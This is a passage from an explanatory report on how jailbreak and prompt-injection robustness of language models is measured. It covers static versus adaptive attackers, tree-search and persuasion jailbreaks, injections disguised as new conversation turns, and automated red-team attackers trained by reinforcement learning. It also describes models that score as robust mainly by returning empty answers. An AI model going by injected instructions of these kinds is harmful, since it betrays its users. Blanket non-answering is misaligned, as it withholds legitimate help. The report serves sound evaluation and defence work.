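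The same ambiguity affects a later result. Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy, quotes an adaptive coding ASR of 0.41% for Claude Fable 5 and 2.09% for Opus 4.8, with 200 attempts per scenario. The Opus 4.5 card's coding figures for 200 attempts are all multiples of 2.5%, which fits a test of 40 scenarios, but no share of 40 scenarios equals 0.41%. Either the test grew to hundreds of scenarios or the new figure is a share of attempts. If it is a share of attempts, comparing it with the earlier 10.0% would greatly exaggerate the improvement.

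No attack on Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. If those scenarios were a random sample of what the agent encounters, that attacker's true success rate could still be about 2%, and a stronger attacker might succeed more often.

OpenAI's system cards also separate kinds of attack. *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has one section for static jailbreaks and another for jailbreaks over several turns of conversation. *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), published on October 7, covers multi-turn jailbreaks and prompt injection separately. Citing that card, Bao Yilong (2026) reports in the Chinese financial outlet Wallstreetcn that both models resisted multi-turn jailbreaks better than GPT-5.6 Sol at every attack budget tested. Comparing models at several budgets is more informative than comparing them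 at one, because their order might depend on the budget chosen.

On indirect prompt injection, Bao gives scores of 97.13% for GPT-6 Sol and 95.80% for GPT-6 Luna, where higher means a better defense. If the score is the share of attacks resisted, about 3% to 4% succeeded. These rates may not be directly comparable to the similar 2.0% for Opus 5 on a Gray Swan benchmark, because that figure allows the attacker 15 attempts and the GPT-6 percentages alone don't show how many were allowed. OpenAI used its automated attacker, GPT-Red, both in these tests and to train models to resist injections. A model may do better against an attacker it has trained with than against an unfamiliar one.

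According to Damianakis and Psounis, Google replays fixed attacks from a public competition, as Anthropic does, and also runs an adaptive attacker. Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood 150 attempts by the adaptive attacker in 60% of tool-use scenarios. When Google restricted the attacker to text disguised as a new turn in the conversation, the model withstood the attempts in only 36%. The unrestricted attacker could have used the same disguise, so its search had missed better attacks.

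### The case for fixed tests

Opus 4.5 with extended thinking had withstood every computer-use attack. In February 2026, VentureBeat reported from the Opus 4.6 system card that the new model, also with extended thinking, failed after 200 attempts 78.6% of the time without safeguards and 57.1% with them. The new model may have been weaker, or the attacker may have been stronger, since Anthropic had said in the Opus 4.5 card that it would develop stronger attacks. It is impossible to tell which from the two scores alone, but running the old attack texts on the new model could have helped.

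The best argument for fixed tests is that when the attacks, scenarios and scoring stay the same, a change in the score beyond random variation comes from the model. Fixed tests are also cheap enough to run on every new version, and outsiders can repeat them. They can still be strong, since ART's stored attacks had a 63.0% success rate against Opus 4.5.

The drawback is that fixed tests become less informative as models improve. TechFeed reports that Anthropic replaced ART because Claude models had nearly saturated it. The new benchmark, which Anthropic developed with Gray Swan, CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute, has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks. On this benchmark, the ASR after 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5.

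Fixed tests are much better for catching regressions than for certifying safety. A worse score is good evidence that a model has lost some protection, but a better score is harder to interpret because the developer may have trained against similar attacks.

### Refusals that look like robustness

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) compares static and adaptive jailbreaks on a much larger set of 7,826 harmful requests. Franco first tested Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 in June 2026 and later added Fable 5.1. The static attacks disguised each request in six standard ways, for example by encoding or splitting it. In the persuasion attack, a language model rewrote the request once without seeing any reply. The tree search, TAP, revised its prompts for up to three steps in response to the target's answers. Franco counted a jailbreak only when at least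 four of five judge models, all from different companies, classified the answer as harmful.

| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static disguises | 0.17% | 0.04% | not run |
| Persuasion, all prompts | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Tree search, all prompts | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| Persuasion, answered prompts only | 3.07% | 0.69% | 9.50% |
| Tree search, answered prompts only | 10.13% | 9.74% | 12.07% |

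The table overstates the gap between static and adaptive attacks because the static rate counts six separate attempts per request, while a tree search counts as one attempt however many prompts it sends. But even if each of the 80 static successes against Opus 4.8 involved a different request, static attacks would have broken only about 1% of requests, compared with 8.5% for the search.

More than half of the successful searches against Fable 5 succeeded at the first step, which weakens the objection that adaptive attackers need unrealistic effort. But the searches were limited to three steps, so the result does not show that longer searches would find few additional successes.

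Franco concludes that Fable 5's advantage over Opus 4.8 under adaptive search was largely due to a higher refusal rate. Across the two attacks, Opus 4.8 answered 91.0% of prompts and Fable 5 only 56.1%. Fable 5 looks clearly more robust when prompts that drew an empty response are counted, but among answered prompts, the tree search did almost equally well against both models.

Reco, a security company, found a similar pattern in its own tests. Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 had nearly identical safety scores, but Fable 5 returned nothing 61% of the time, compared with 1% for Opus 4.8.

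An empty answer defeats the attacker, so the rate over all prompts is the right one for estimating harm. But because all the requests were harmful, this rate can't distinguish a model that detects danger from one that often returns nothing to anybody. Only testing on a matching set of harmless requests can do that. The rates for answered prompts are also hard to compare, because each model answered a different set. If Fable 5 declined the most dangerous requests, the similar rates of 10.13% and 9.74% come from different mixtures of requests.

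Refusals cannot explain the persuasion results, because the differences remain among answered prompts. The newer Fable 5.1 did much worse than Fable 5, but Franco had also changed the attacker model between the two rounds, from a version of Qwen3-32B to a version of Qwen3.8-27B, so some of the difference may come from better persuasion. The rewrites required no feedback, so Franco could have kept the attack constant by reusing the Fable 5 rewrites on Fable 5.1.

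### Many successes, few techniques

A large attack budget is less useful if the attacker uses it on variations of one idea. Variety also matters for training, because developers use successful attacks to teach the next model to resist them. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared two attackers that use reinforcement learning, PISmith and RL-Hammer. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) gives the size of their collections.

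| Attacker | Training tasks broken | Working attacks collected | Worst ASR after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| PISmith | 68.75% | 7,132 | 47.5% |
| RL-Hammer | 33.39% | 4,282 | 27.5% |

Both attackers targeted the small model Qwen3-4B on 560 tasks. The researchers retrained the model on each attacker's collection, then tested it with three attacks it had not seen. Training on the more successful attacker's collection produced the weaker defense.

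The last column represents 19 and 11 hijackings in 40 cases. Chance alone would produce a gap that wide up to about one time in ten, but it is a less likely explanation because the same pattern appeared in three of four setups. As in the tests of RETA, the 40 cases were ones that simple attacks had already broken, so the rates are not typical of ordinary tasks.

He and colleagues attribute the result partly to repetition. Reinforcement learning rewards the attacker for each success, so once it finds a trick that works, such as telling the agent that the user's task is already finished, it keeps using it. Both tools include measures to encourage variety, but these respond to differences in wording, so RL-Hammer could satisfy its measure by changing capitalization or adding irrelevant text.

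PIPETTE breaks successful attacks into recurring components and gives the attacker an extra reward when a success does not fit the components found so far. It also retrains the agent to resist injections while completing the user's task. After retraining, stored attacks succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average against the two small models in Zorz's account. Attackers that revised their texts over about 250 tries broke up to 10% of the 40 weak cases on the three models tested this way. With no attack present, the retrained Qwen3-4B completed 64.95% of tasks, up from 61.86% before, so its resistance did not come from abandoning tasks.

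Damianakis and Psounis measure the variety of attacks with a published taxonomy of six classes, 34 techniques and 132 sub-techniques. Their attacker writes an injection for every sub-technique, then revises the ones that fail. On AgentDojo, it found successful examples of more than 90% of the techniques against Qwen3.6-35B, while no other attacker tested exceeded 65%. Their attacker could have an advantage because its search follows the same taxonomy that defines the score, although the researchers labeled every attacker's texts by the same procedure.

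They also cite ASPIRE, a system that measured both success and variety. A search that only refined successful attacks had an ASR of 45.5% and found 24 distinct vulnerabilities. A search that only looked for new attacks had an ASR of 40.0% but found 81 distinct vulnerabilities.

A search that tried only a few techniques gives weaker evidence that it came near the best attack. Variety still does not replace attack success rate, because an attacker needs only one technique that works. Automated attackers can lose variety even at leading developers. Damianakis and Psounis report that GPT-Red settled on a narrow class of strategies when OpenAI trained it against a single defender. Google now rewards its attacker for new ways of manipulating the model instead of new wordings.

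### What an adaptive score must disclose

He et al. distinguish two kinds of adaptive attacker. A defense-adaptive attacker knows how the defense works, while an iterative-adaptive attacker revises an attack after seeing the result. An attacker can be one without being the other, so a report should state what the attacker knew about the defense and what feedback it received. It should also state whether the attacker knew the user's task.

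Papers should report the number of attempts beside every success rate, preferably with results at several budgets. This number is not enough to compare different attackers, because some train in advance and the computation per attempt varies widely. Damianakis and Psounis estimate that, with training included, one attempt by their attacker takes 0.6 seconds of GPU time, compared with 2.9 to 14.5 seconds for three others.

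Readers also need to know whether the percentage is the share of attempts that succeeded or the share of scenarios broken at least once. The number of scenarios matters too, because each one can change the result more when there are fewer of them. If the testers chose cases that earlier attacks had already broken, the rate applies only to those cases.

The scoring rule can matter as much as the attack. In Franco's study, the combined rate for persuasion and tree search on Opus 4.8 was 10.39% if one of the five judges' votes was enough, 5.76% if four had to agree and 1.37% if all five did. Requiring four votes instead of one also changed which of the three models was least robust, from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5.1.

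Finally, a report should identify the exact versions of the model and the attacker, list the safeguards that were running, and give the share of harmless tasks the model completed under the same settings. Testers who keep the attack texts can run them on the next model to help check whether it has lost protection against known attacks, along with a new adaptive search for weaknesses those texts miss.
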